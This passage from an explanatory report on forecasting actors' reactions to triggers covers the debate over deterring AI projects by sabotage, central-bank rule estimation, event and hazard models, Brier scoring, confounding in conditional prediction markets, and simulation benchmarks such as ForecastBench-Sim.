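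Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, dispute the game itself, arguing that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. This makes L in the formula roughly zero, so the bid is worth making whenever sabotage is less than certain. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and that rivals could escalate. The threat of escalation raises L only if the bidding state believes that its rival would risk a war.

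Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that rivals could recognise the trigger. Spies can count chips and data centres, but they might not detect a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed far less hardware than its American competitors. A state could miss a breakthrough and so fail to respond, or it could mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and attack without cause.

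Speed could make this worse. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the objection that a recursion might take only days or weeks, and answer that most projections give months to years. Wildeford doubts the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He and Oscar Delaney have also questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead when they are only months apart. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* sets out what would have to change before the threat could deter. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable.

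Analysts also disagree about whether a rival has much reason to attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country disarm a nuclear-armed opponent, because the opponent could hide, disperse or disguise its weapons. Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders act on what they believe, so fear of such a capability could prompt an attack even if the capability is imaginary. His point is a reason to base the trigger on what intelligence agencies say publicly, even when they are mistaken. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a different strategy, in which the United States makes its AI sector resilient enough to withstand a crisis. If states can do this, sabotage achieves less and threats of it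 are less believable.

The critics have the stronger case on forecasting. The argument gives good reasons to expect states to consider sabotage, but it doesn't justify a probability near 80%, because L, q and the visibility of the trigger are all guesses.

### When to build a game

A game-theoretic model is worth building when a few actors each base their choice on what they expect the others to do, and no record of past behavior covers the situation. For example, it could help predict whether leading companies would join a mutual slowdown. It is also useful when someone plans to change the rules, because how companies behaved without a limit on development speed is a poor guide to how they would behave under one.

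An actor's separate reaction function predicts as well as a game-theoretic model when the other actors cannot respond within the window, or when the actor would do the same whatever they did. The President's executive order after a fatal accident is close to such a case, as is a regulator's decision to open an investigation, which hardly depends on what the company does next.

Anyone who builds a game should run it with several sets of plausible payoffs. If the most likely response stays the same, the forecast deserves some weight. If it changes, as it did when the value of delay went from 4 to 8, the company's record of past releases is probably the better guide. Game theorists were no more accurate than unaided judges in Green's later study, so it makes sense to take starting probabilities from a log if one exists, and use the game to find claims that cannot all be true.

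## Comparison with statistical models

Game-theoretic models need payoffs that outsiders mostly have to guess. Statistical models instead estimate an actor's reaction function from its past responses, as the count of China's replies to chip controls did, but most need far more data than that count used. With enough data, regression can show how an actor's response grows with the size of the trigger, an event study can trace what follows a shock day by day, and a hazard model can estimate how long a response will take.

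### Estimating a central bank's rule

Economists have practised mostly on central banks. Brookings' *What is a 'reaction function' in central banking?* traces the attempt back to 1963, when William Dewald and Harry Johnson inferred the Federal Reserve's priorities from how it had responded to unemployment and prices. An analyst today feeds in a history of interest rates, inflation and output, and gets back a set of weights. In its simplest form, the equation is

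i_t = a + bπ_t + cy_t + e_t

where i_t is the interest rate in quarter t, π_t is inflation, y_t is the output gap and e_t is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. Regression finds the a, b and c that make the sum of the squared e's as small as possible. If b comes out at 1.5, the bank has typically set its rate 1.5 points higher for each extra point of inflation.

A rule that fits one period well can fail badly in another. *Beyond the Taylor Rule* (Nakamura, Riblier and Steinsson, 2025) applied Taylor's formula, with its original weights, to the years from 1965 to early 2025. The formula fits reasonably well from 1987 to 2002. The Fed's rate was up to 2.5 percentage points below the formula between 2003 and 2006, and 2.2 points below on average from 2012 to 2019. The gap reached 11.25 points in early 2022, when inflation was surging and the Fed's rate was still near zero.

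An analyst could shrink these gaps by re-estimating the weights or trying other measures of inflation. But Nakamura and colleagues warn that a rule adjusted this way may fit the past by luck, because the usual samples span only about half a dozen business cycles. Neighbouring quarters resemble each other, so a hundred of them contain much less evidence than a hundred independent cases would. The same is true of a hundred weekly news reports about one dispute over AI chips.

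### Feedback and hindsight

A central bank influences the inflation it responds to. If it cuts its rate for a reason unrelated to inflation and the cut pushes inflation up, the data will contain a period of low rates and high inflation. This makes the bank look less responsive to inflation than it is.

Carvalho, Nechio and Tristão (2021), in *Taylor Rule Estimation by OLS*, calculate the size of the error. In their simplest model, the estimated weight on inflation is too low by s/k, where s is the share of the variation in inflation that comes from the bank's own surprise moves, and k is how far a one-point surprise moves inflation. With illustrative values of 10% for s and 0.5 for k, a true weight of 1.5 would be estimated as 1.3. They conclude that the error is usually small for central banks, because surprise moves explain little of the variation in inflation.

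AI developers probably cause much more of what they respond to. OpenAI's releases affect when Anthropic releases a model, and Anthropic's releases affect OpenAI in turn. With s at 50% and the same k, a true weight of 1.5 would be estimated as 0.5. A regulator known for fast investigations creates a similar problem. It deters careful companies from taking risks, so its record will consist mostly of incidents at careless ones.

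The analyst should also use the figures the actor had when it decided, because statisticians revise output data and economists change their estimates of how much an economy could produce. If a central bank following Taylor's formula believes that output is 3% below potential when it is really 1% above, it will set its rate two points too low without departing from its rule.

This may have happened in the 1970s. Nakamura and colleagues cite the economist Athanasios Orphanides's finding that Taylor's formula fits the Fed's behaviour from 1966 to 1979 well when tested on the data available at the time. Many economists consider the Fed's policy in those years its worst mistake since the Great Depression, but the main fault may have been an over-optimistic view of the economy's potential. Because actors respond to the figures they have at the time, a log of AI incidents should keep the death toll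 first reported.

### The rule that observers expect

Economists can also estimate the rule that observers believe a central bank follows. *Changing Perceptions and Post-Pandemic Monetary Policy* (Bauer, Pflueger and Sunderam, 2024) does this with a monthly survey in which professional forecasters predict interest rates, inflation and growth. If forecasters who expect higher inflation also expect higher interest rates, they evidently believe that the Fed responds to inflation.

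In September 2021 the two forecasts were unrelated, so the perceived weight on inflation was close to zero. By 2023 it was about one. The bond market's response to inflation news changed in a similar way. Before the Fed began raising rates in March 2022, news that inflation was 0.1 points above expectations had essentially no effect on the two-year bond yield. Afterwards, the same surprise raised the yield by 0.096 points.

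This method could work for AI actors even before any trigger has occurred. Suppose several forecasters each estimate the chance of a fatal AI incident this quarter and the chance that the President signs an executive order on AI. If they all believe in the same reaction function, then

P(order) = baseline + lift × P(incident)

Forecasters who put the chance of an incident at 10% might put the chance of an order at 44%, while those who put an incident at 50% might put an order at 60%. Dividing the 16-point difference in order forecasts by the 40-point difference in incident forecasts gives a perceived lift of 0.4, or 40 percentage points. The calculation fails if forecasters who expect more incidents also expect more orders for some other reason, such as a belief that AI is advancing quickly.

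But observers can all be wrong. Six months after that September survey, the Fed began its fastest rate increases in 40 years. Bauer and colleagues think the forecasters learned the rule mainly by watching the Fed raise rates. *Perceptions about Monetary Policy*, by the same three economists, also found that forecasters revise their view of the rule after the Fed acts. Perceived rules are therefore a useful check on a forecaster's own estimate, but they are poor evidence about an actor that hasn't yet faced a serious test.

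### Tracing what follows a shock

An event study measures what happens in the days after a dated event. Ostry, Lloyd and Corsetti (2025), in *Trading blows*, a Bank of England working paper, examined how the dollar responded to 35 American tariff announcements, threats and actions from 2018 to 2020. They measured each one by multiplying the tariff rate by the share of imports it covered. For example, a 25% tariff on $100 billion of goods, out of $2.5 trillion in total imports, counts as a shock of 1%. Leaving out the control variables, their equation is

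e_(t+h) − e_(t−1) = α + β₁S + β₂(S × R) + δR + u

The left side is the percentage change in the dollar's value from the day before the event to h business days after it. S is the size of the shock, and u is the unexplained part. R is 1 if China, the EU or Canada threatened, announced or imposed a tariff of its own within seven days, and 0 otherwise. The effect of a one-point shock is β₁ without retaliation and β₁ + β₂ with it.

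Across all 35 events, a one-point shock raised the dollar by an average of about 1% over four weeks. The dollar rose more when nobody retaliated and hardly moved when somebody did. For the 14 events that affected countries other than China, the dollar rose by up to 1.5% without retaliation. Retaliation lowered that response by nearly six points at most, enough to make the dollar fall. A claim about how currency traders respond to tariffs would therefore need retaliation as a state condition.

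The distinction helps explain April 2025, when Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country and the dollar fell by more than 6% against the euro. Other countries were retaliating, and the dollar had fallen in such cases before, although many commentators thought its fall contradicted economics. The surprise was that long-term bond yields rose, since they had fallen after the earlier tariffs.

Fourteen events, some with retaliation and some without, are few for such an estimate. Forecasters also cannot know R on the day of the announcement. Ostry and colleagues assume that markets already expected whatever retaliation came. Merendino and Monacelli (2026) use a different state condition and find that tariffs raise the dollar when uncertainty about trade policy is low and lower it when uncertainty is high. April 2025 had both retaliation and high uncertainty, so it cannot be used to tell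 which matters more.

An event study works best when the shock comes from outside. If two actors keep responding to each other, a vector autoregression may be more suitable. It takes several series, such as weekly counts of hostile acts by the United States and China, and predicts each from the recent values of all of them:

y_t = c + Ay_(t−1) + u_t

Here y_t lists this week's counts, c is a list of constants, A is a table of weights and u_t is the part of y_t that past counts do not explain. Richardson's arms race equations have much the same form, but in this model the analyst estimates the weights from data.

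Suppose, using invented weights, that each American act this week leads to 0.5 further American acts and 0.4 Chinese ones next week, while each Chinese act leads to 0.3 further Chinese acts and 0.2 American ones. An unexpected burst of ten American acts would add five American and four Chinese acts the following week, and about three of each the week after. The model does not identify who responded to whom within a single week, which matters because China's fastest reply to a chip control took one day.

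Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt (2011), in *Racing Horses*, compared several models of this kind on relations between China and Taiwan. They criticise other political forecasters for not justifying the period of data they use. A short period may miss slow patterns, while a long one may include behaviour the actor has since abandoned.

### The time until a response

Hazard models come from studies of survival, where the event is a death. For a reaction function, the event is the response. The most common version is

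h(t) = h₀(t)e^(βx)

where h(t) is the rate at which responses arrive on day t among cases still waiting for one. The usual pattern over time is h₀(t), and x is a circumstance that speeds up or slows down the response. If x is 1 in an election year and β is 0.7, responses arrive about twice as fast in election years, because e^0.7 is about 2. The chance of a response by day T is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the daily rates up to T.

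In the log of chip controls, China responded after one, three and ten days in three cases and had not responded after 30 days in the fourth. Counting only the first ten days after each trigger, there were three responses in 1 + 3 + 10 + 10 = 24 days of waiting, a rate of 0.125 per day. At that rate, the chance of a response within ten days is 1 − e^(−1.25), or 71%. From day 11 to day 30, the fourth case added 20 days of waiting and no response.

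A hazard model can also use a window that is still open. By 5 December 2026, 19 days had passed since the November chip rule without a new Chinese export restriction. Adding the first ten days lowers the early rate to 3/34 per day and the ten-day chance of a response to 59%. The other nine days go into the later period, which still has no responses, though its true rate is unlikely to be zero. Almost all the foreign responses to tariffs in Ostry and colleagues' data also came early, within a week.

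### Too few triggers, and what to borrow

Data on AI actors are rarely good enough to fit a statistical model. A common rule of thumb is to have ten cases of the rarer outcome for each weight in the model. In the chip log, the rarer outcome is no response, which occurred in only one closed window. The triggers also differ in kind. Ostry and colleagues could put all tariffs on one scale, but no obvious scale covers both a ban on chips and a rule about foreign subsidiaries.

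Romer and Romer (2026) judged even Jerome Powell's eight years as Fed chair too short to produce fresh estimates of how monetary policy affected the economy. Instead, they read the minutes of the Fed's meetings to learn why policymakers acted and whether their reasons made sense at the time. AI companies publish no such minutes, though lawsuits sometimes reveal internal emails. Statistical models are most promising for model releases and share prices, which provide far more data than bans or treaties.

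When one actor's record is too short, a forecaster can pool the records of several. *Monetary Policy Decisions by the World's Central Banks using Real-Time Data* (Schmidt-Hebbel and Muñoz, 2012) combined about 4,100 monthly observations from 28 central banks. It found that the banks gave forecast inflation nearly ten times as much weight as past inflation, and that last month's interest rate strongly predicts this month's. A model can therefore fit well largely by predicting little change, and a model of AI legislation could look accurate for the same reason.

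Pooling data from different actors can produce an average that describes none of them. Schmidt-Hebbel and Muñoz found that central banks with an explicit inflation target responded to inflation forecasts and ignored growth forecasts, while the other banks did the opposite. Forecasters should likewise model AI regulators that can fine companies separately from those that can only advise.

A compromise is to pull each actor's estimate towards the group average, which statisticians call shrinkage. With n cases of the actor's own, the estimate is

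[n/(n + m)] × own rate + [m/(n + m)] × group rate

where m says how many cases the group average is worth. Suppose regulators in general open an investigation after 30% of incidents, and m is 8. A regulator that has investigated both of its two incidents gets an estimate of 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 30%, or 44%. One that has investigated 16 out of 20 gets 66%. If the regulators behave very differently from each other, m should be smaller. The formula used for the chip log does the same thing, with m at 2 and a group rate of 50%.

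Political scientists get more data from conflicts by counting small acts as well as large ones. They code each threat, protest, visit or agreement reported in the news as hostile or cooperative, often score its intensity, and total the results by week or month. An analyst could do this for a regulator and an AI company, counting fines and demands for documents as hostile and joint tests and approvals as cooperative. That might give dozens of observations a year. However, the counts rise when journalists pay more attention, and an actor's rule for small acts may not hold for drastic ones. For example, a regulator that often demands documents may never suspend a model.

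### How rules change

More data will not help if the actor has stopped following the rule that produced the data. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that people's behaviour depends on the policies they expect, so patterns estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Masciandaro notes that the traditional models took the economic environment as given.

The Lucas critique is most serious for interventional forecasts, where somebody wants to use an estimated pattern to choose a new policy, because the new policy can change that pattern. Suppose AI companies report 80 incidents a year to an agency that investigates one in ten. The agency then promises to investigate every report, and plans for 80 investigations. Companies now have a reason to withhold reports, and submit only 20. The planners wrongly assumed that the number of reports would stay the same, and an official who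 sees it fall may mistakenly conclude that AI has become safer.

A change of leader can also change the rule. Judd and Rudebusch (1998), at the San Francisco Fed, estimated separate rules for three of the Fed's chairs:

| Chair | Response to inflation above target | Response to output |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Burns, 1970–78 | Not statistically significant | Responded to the output gap |
| Paul Volcker, 1979–87 | Close to 0.5 | 1.5, to growth relative to potential |
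| Alan Greenspan, from 1987 | 0.54 | 0.99, to the output gap |

The weights apply to the interest rate minus inflation, so a weight of 0.54 means Greenspan's Fed eventually raised the ordinary rate by 1.54 points for each extra point of inflation. The equation explained two thirds of the quarterly variation under Greenspan and slightly less than half under Volcker.

Burns appears to have cared less about inflation than his successors, but he may instead have misjudged the economy's potential, as Judd and Rudebusch concede and Orphanides's results support. The difference matters for forecasting because better statistics might have been enough to change the Fed's behaviour if Burns had the wrong figures, but only a new chair or outside pressure would have changed it if he had the wrong priorities.

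The Fed changed leaders again in 2026. At his first meeting as chair, in June, Kevin Warsh said little about how he would decide on interest rates, and Brookings reports that he gave no real answer when a journalist asked for the principles behind his reaction function. A forecaster could treat Warsh as a new member of a group of chairs, starting from the group's average and giving his own decisions more weight as they accumulate. The same approach would also suit a new head of an AI company.

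Actors can also adapt once they recognise a pattern. Share prices fell sharply when Trump announced his tariffs in April 2025. By September, investors barely reacted to a 100% tariff on branded medicines, according to *All bark, no bite* (Roytburg, 2025). They may have learned to expect him to back down. But this tariff also had large exemptions, and the economy had held up better than economists expected, which could also explain the muted reaction.

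Investors still reacted to Trump's threats. *Wall Street is once again banking on the TACO trade* (Pringle, 2026) reports that American shares fell 2.7% in one day in October 2025 when Trump escalated his dispute with China, and 2.1% on 20 January 2026 over his threat of tariffs on European countries that opposed his bid for Greenland. A smaller fall need not mean that investors are following a new rule. If a tariff would cut share prices by 8% and investors think there is a one-in-four chance that Trump will impose it, roughly the rate at which he had carried out past threats, prices should fall by 2%. The same rule would have produced a much larger fall when investors expected him to follow through.

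Investors' calm may change what Trump does. Pringle quotes Henry Allen of Deutsche Bank, who argued in 2025 that strong markets made higher tariffs more likely by giving the administration confidence. If Trump retreats because markets fall, and markets stay calm because investors expect him to retreat, neither pattern can last unchanged.

### Checking for a change and revising the claim

The simplest check compares the response rate before and after a date. The date should come from outside the log, such as the day a new director took office, because an author who tries every possible date will probably find a striking difference. Suppose an agency investigated six of eight incidents under its old director and one of five under the new one. If the change of director made no difference and the seven investigations were spread at random over the 13 incidents, at most one would fall under the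 new director about 9% of the time. These counts are therefore only weak evidence of a change.

Such checks are weakest just after a change, when forecasters need them most. *Shifting Correlations* (2026) tests whether major tariff announcements changed how uncertainty about trade policy affects the link between shares and Treasury bills. It could not test the 2 April 2025 announcement because too few observations followed it.

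An actor can also seem to have changed its reaction function when it is applying the same rule to a larger trigger. Fewer than half of the American tariff events of 2018–20 drew retaliation within a week, while all those in the week after 2 April 2025 did. The April tariffs amounted to a shock of about 14%, compared with less than 2% for the largest earlier one. Other governments may therefore have always been willing to retaliate against tariffs that large, though they may also have become more willing to retaliate in general.

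An author who decides that the rule has changed should date the new version, keep the old version's score and make the new version predict something the old one did not. Suppose an analyst claimed in 2025 that if a tariff threat makes American shares fall by 5%, there is a 70% chance that Trump withdraws it within 14 days. In January 2026 Trump dropped the Greenland tariffs a day after shares fell by 2.1%, a drop that Bloomberg's *Trump's Tariff Backpedal Rewards Faithful TACO Dip Buyers* (2026) calls far smaller than some had thought necessary. Shares had not fallen by 5%, so the claim gets no score for this retreat. The retreat instead counts towards the baseline, which lowers the claim's lift.

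The analyst might now lower the threshold to 2%. If the new version is dated 22 January 2026, it can be scored only on later threats, because January's retreat prompted the change. The analyst should also derive a new prediction from it, for example that Trump carries out threats more often when shares fall by less than 2% than when they fall by more. If that prediction fails, the analyst has probably just fitted the threshold to January's retreat, which Trump himself attributed instead to a "framework" agreement with NATO on Greenland's future.

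## Scoring the claims once triggers occur

The same procedure can score any claim, whether its probability came from a log, a role-play, a game or a regression. It requires a record of the claim from before the trigger, a source that establishes what happened, and a baseline to compare the score with.

### From register to score

The author enters each claim in a register, a dated list that nobody can edit afterwards. Each entry also records three probabilities: the author's own, the baseline rate, and the estimate of an unaided forecaster, who has read the claim but not the evidence behind it. This forecaster can be a colleague or a language model. The author should collect all three probabilities before the trigger occurs, because people's estimates tend to shift toward the outcome once they know it.

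Each entry also needs an expiry date. If the trigger has not occurred by then, the claim is void and counts neither for nor against the author, who predicted only what would happen after the trigger. If the trigger does occur, the author waits until the window closes and then checks the named source to see whether the response came.

The register below has five claims, one of them void. (The probabilities and outcomes are invented.) The Brier score follows each probability in brackets.

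| Claim | Outcome | Author | Baseline | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a rival's release, a company releases a new model within 30 days | Yes | 60% (0.16) | 50% (0.25) | 80% (0.04) |
| After AI agents disable a hospital's computers, the AI agency opens an investigation within 90 days | Yes | 80% (0.04) | 30% (0.49) | 90% (0.01) |
| After the same outage, the legislature passes an AI law within 90 days | No | 5% (0.00) | 2% (0.00) | 30% (0.09) |
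| After evidence that its model helps amateurs make biological weapons, a company stops selling it within 60 days | No | 44% (0.19) | 15% (0.02) | 70% (0.49) |
| After an AI incident kills ten people, the President signs an order within 90 days | Void | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| **Average of the four scored claims** | | **0.10** | **0.19** | **0.16** |

The author did best, but four claims are too few to prove much. If just one outcome had been different, and the company had stopped selling its model, the unaided forecaster would have beaten the author, averaging 0.06 against 0.13.

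Void claims stay in the register, so that readers can see how many there were.

The Brier score is a poor guide to very unlikely responses. Suppose one forecaster gives a drastic response a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%. If it happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 1.00, almost the same, although the second forecaster thought it a hundred times less likely. The logarithmic score, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them, at 6.6 and 13.3. Reporting both scores makes sense when a register contains many such claims.

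*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that ranking authors by average score can also reward gambling. Suppose ten claims concern a government that will respond 90% of the time if one party wins the next election and 10% of the time if the other does, and the election is a toss-up. An honest author says 50% for every claim and scores 0.25. A gambler who says 90% for every claim expects a score of 0.09 if the first party wins and 0.73 if the second does. That is much worse on average, but half the time the gambler tops the ranking. Adding a state condition that names the party in office removes this incentive, because the election then voids the half of the claims that name the losing party, and the rest measure what the author knows about the winning one.

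### Did the trigger matter?

Suppose an actor responds after six of ten triggers but does the same thing in five of ten comparable periods without a trigger. The lift is ten percentage points, or one extra response. Counting only the responses after triggers would make the reaction look stronger than it is.

If triggers made no difference and the 11 responses fell at random over the 20 periods, there would be a 50% chance of at least six landing in the ten periods that followed a trigger. The record is therefore no evidence that the actor reacts to the trigger. Even nine responses in those ten periods would not be conclusive if there were still five in the ten ordinary periods, since at least nine would land there by chance 7% of the time. But six would be good evidence if the actor had done the same thing in only one of the ordinary periods, because that would happen by chance only 3% of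 the time.

China's responses to American chip controls pass this test despite the small sample. In the log, China responded to three of four triggers, while it imposed new restrictions in only about four of 45 ordinary 30-day periods. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. That probability would rise to 6.5% if a fuller search found restrictions in 11 of the 45 periods, so the result depends on carefully counting restrictions in ordinary periods.

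Those periods have to be comparable. Governments do more about AI each year, so a baseline from 2023 would be too low for a trigger in 2026 and would exaggerate the lift. The author should use periods of the same length as the window, from the same years, that meet the same state conditions and do not overlap with any trigger's window. The author should also record the rule for choosing the periods in the register, because an author who chooses them after seeing the responses can produce almost any lift.

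### How many triggers it takes

Suppose the baseline rate is 40% and the author claims that the actor responds to 70% of triggers. The number of fired triggers needed to tell these rates apart is roughly

n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the baseline rate and p₁ the claimed rate. The 1.645 limits the chance of seeing a reaction where there is none to 5%. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance, known as the test's power, of detecting the reaction if the claim is right. With 0.4 and 0.7, n comes to 15.8, or about 16.

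The author could accept the claim if at least ten of 16 triggers draw a response. If the true response rate is 40%, the author will wrongly accept the claim about 6% of the time, and if it is 70%, the author will fail to accept it about 18% of the time. Keeping the chance of wrongly accepting the claim below 5% takes 19 triggers.

This assumes that the author knows the baseline exactly. If the author has to estimate it from an equal number of ordinary periods, the test needs about 33 triggers and 33 periods. The size of the lift matters even more. Five triggers are enough to tell 70% from 10%, but telling 60% from 50%, as in the claim about the rival's release, takes about 150 triggers.

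Few AI actors will ever face 16 scorable triggers. American chip controls produced four in about four years. At that rate, reaching 16 would take another 12 years, and neither government is likely to follow the same rule for that long.

### Getting more out of a few triggers

One remedy is to pool claims about different actors and test whether their author, or the method behind them, beats the baseline. Forty claims from role-play, covering twenty companies and agencies, may provide a good deal of evidence about how well role-play predicts, even if they provide little about any one agency.

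Even then, small differences in skill are hard to detect. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 1,417 questions that can detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score. The smallest detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so 40 comparable claims might detect one of about 0.024. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 comparison in which the general public's combined forecasts scored 0.121 and those of superforecasters scored 0.096, a difference of 0.025. Forty independent claims could therefore just about separate a good forecaster from an excellent one. Claims about the same incident are not independent, so ten of them count for little more than one.

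Scoring the timing also provides more information from each trigger. Suppose two authors both give a response a 60% chance within 90 days. One expects any response to come within the first ten days, and the other thinks every day is equally likely. The response comes on day 5. Both score 0.16 on the yes-or-no claim. But each forecast also implies a probability that the response will have come by day 1, day 2 and so on, so the author can calculate a Brier score for each of the 90 days and average them. The first forecast then scores 0.16 and the second 0.47.

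Scoring intermediate steps helps in a similar way. The 44% chance that the company stops selling its model rested partly on a 60% chance that the company accepts the evidence. If the company rejects the evidence, the 60% estimate scores 0.36 and the estimates for the later steps are void. The author then has reason to doubt the reasoning behind the 60% estimate, but no reason yet to change the rest.

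### When trigger and response share a cause

A claim can pass all these tests and still mislead someone who wants to bring about the trigger. For example, a faulty model can lead to both the government inquiry into an AI company and a delay to the company's next model, so the inquiry may predict the delay without causing it.

Suppose that 30% of new models have a serious fault. A faulty model leads to an inquiry 60% of the time and to a delay 50% of the time. For a sound model, the figures are 10% and 5%. Suppose also that inquiries have no effect on delays. Then 72% of inquiries concern faulty models, and the share of inquiries followed by a delay is

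0.72 × 50% + 0.28 × 5% = 37%

Without an inquiry, the share is 12%, so the lift is 25 percentage points. A forecaster who does not know which models are faulty cannot score better than by forecasting 37% after each inquiry. Now suppose a campaign group persuades the government to open an inquiry into a company chosen at random. The chance of a delay is then 18.5%, the same as it would have been without the group's efforts.

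The Brier score can't reveal this mistake, because it only compares the forecast with what happened. The order of events doesn't reveal it either. The delay can't have caused the inquiry, which came first, but the fault came before both and could have caused both. An analyst could compare companies whose models have similar known faults, though the government may know of faults that the analyst doesn't. Looking for triggers that occur by chance is more reliable. If an agency chooses companies for inspection by lot, faulty models are no more common among those it inspects than among the rest, so the lift measures the effect of inspection.

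Conditional prediction markets have the same problem. In these markets, traders bet on an outcome and get their money back if a stated condition isn't met. Robin Hanson proposed using them to choose policies, a system called futarchy. Traders would predict national welfare in two markets, one conditional on the government adopting a policy and the other on it not doing so, and the government would choose the option with the higher predicted welfare.

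*Prediction Markets are Confounded* objected in 2015 that such prices do not measure causal effects. Dynomight has since developed the objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, which gives the example of a market on nuclear war if President Trump imposes a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the risk that American and Russian forces fight each other, and also that a president who ordered a no-fly zone must be in an aggressive mood and might do other dangerous things. The price would reflect both, so it would overstate the danger of the no-fly zone itself.

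Letting the market make the decision does not solve the problem. Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads, with a probability of 59%, or always lands tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, and those who bet on the other coin get their money back. Coin A is the better choice, but suppose that everyone learns the truth about coin B before the decision. A contract on B bought at price p is then worth

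0.59 × $1 + 0.41 × p

because the buyer gets a refund if B turns out to be the tails coin. This is more than p whenever p is below $1, so traders keep bidding the price up. When a user of the prediction market Manifold set up this game, the price of coin B rose to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. That article compares the experiment to gerrymandering, an abuse that careful design can limit.

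Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that the price is badly biased in this case, but attributes the bias to timing, because new information arrives after traders set the price and before anyone decides. He suggests announcing the time of the decision just beforehand and letting people with inside information trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he suggests holding a market before each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options. These remedies might work for a company board, but it is hard to imagine a government letting its officials bet on whether to ban an AI model, and governments routinely learn more between the first predictions and the decision.

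Random decisions are another remedy. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a market on whether scientific findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. Only a few studies can be repeated, so traders might ignore the ones that seem unlikely to be chosen. The paper proposes choosing studies at random and dividing the payoffs by the chance of selection. With a 5% chance, a winning bet pays 20 times as much, which makes every study equally worth a trader's attention. An AI agency that could investigate only one minor incident in 20 could do the same. It would get forecasts of what an investigation would achieve, and the randomly chosen investigations would later test them.

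Most triggers can't be assigned at random, so the forecaster should label the claim as conditional and keep it out of decisions about whether to cause the trigger. Some software already makes this distinction. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a tool that forecasts an outcome with and without a condition, and directs users to a different function if they control the condition.

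### Running history twice

The obvious way to learn what an intervention does is to rerun history without it. Since 2017, researchers have tried this in simulated worlds.

The US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, started a programme called FOCUS to improve answers to questions such as "how would history have been different if this actor had done something else on that date?" Analysts answer such questions whenever they draw lessons from a failure, but *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* states that there was little research on how often their answers are right. IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations, in which the organisers could change one event and see what followed.

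One of these simulations was the strategy game Civilization V. Philip Tetlock, who worked on the programme, described it to 80,000 Hours in 2019. Participants read a "world report" on a game between computer-controlled civilisations, then forecast how it would have gone if something had been different at, say, turn 100. The rules barred machine learning because a computer could have replayed the game millions of times, which no analyst can do with real history. Some people who knew the game very well made poor forecasts, while others who knew little about it did reasonably well using simple statistical rules. Tetlock called the work unfinished and did not know how far the results would apply to the real world.

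IARPA says that FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn from the past. The published evidence is scattered, and the programme's archived page just links to Google Scholar. A poster by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, reports some results. Teams of three spent 12 hours over six days on 18 questions about one of five simulations. Each member drew up a causal model with at least five factors, made a forecast, discussed it with the team and revised it. Combining members' early and final forecasts reduced the team's error by 0.0066 compared with a simple average of the final ones. Giving more weight to members who had been accurate about what happened in the game increased the error by 0.0019. Both effects are tiny, but the second is a reason not to assume that people with a good record on conditional forecasts will also be good at interventional ones.

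The Forecasting Research Institute has since built a similar test for language models. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. Five computer-controlled civilisations play to turn 60. The forecaster then receives a report on each one's cities, treasury, technology and wars, and answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities by turn 240. The version published in June has 4,655 yes-or-no questions. The nine models in the main comparison had average Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313, so some did worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

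To test interventional forecasts, the researchers copied the saved game at turn 60, either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury, and let the copy run on. All nine models predicted the altered games better, on average, with information about the change than without it. Brier scores improved by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

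A model might change its forecasts merely because a question contains the word "if". In a placebo check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.165 when given a condition with no real content and 0.169 when given no condition, so the wording alone made almost no difference. With the real switch to a republic, the score worsened to 0.360. The model was evidently reacting to the content of the condition, but its forecasts were much worse than a constant 50%, so forecasts can remain poor even when knowing about a change improves them.

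The largest limitation for predicting governments and companies is that the opponents, Freeciv's civilisations, follow fixed rules. They do not replace their leaders, learn from past crises or read forecasts about themselves, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not transfer to more human-like adversaries. The tests with people were also small, with ten participants answering 24 questions, and their combined forecasts were no better than giving every possible answer equal probability.

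A follow-up in November, also called *ForecastBench-Sim*, replayed each saved game 1,000 times. If a civilisation went to war in 300 of the replays, the true probability was about 30%, and Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) could measure how far each forecast was from that figure. Forecasts of real events can't be scored this way because each event happens only once.

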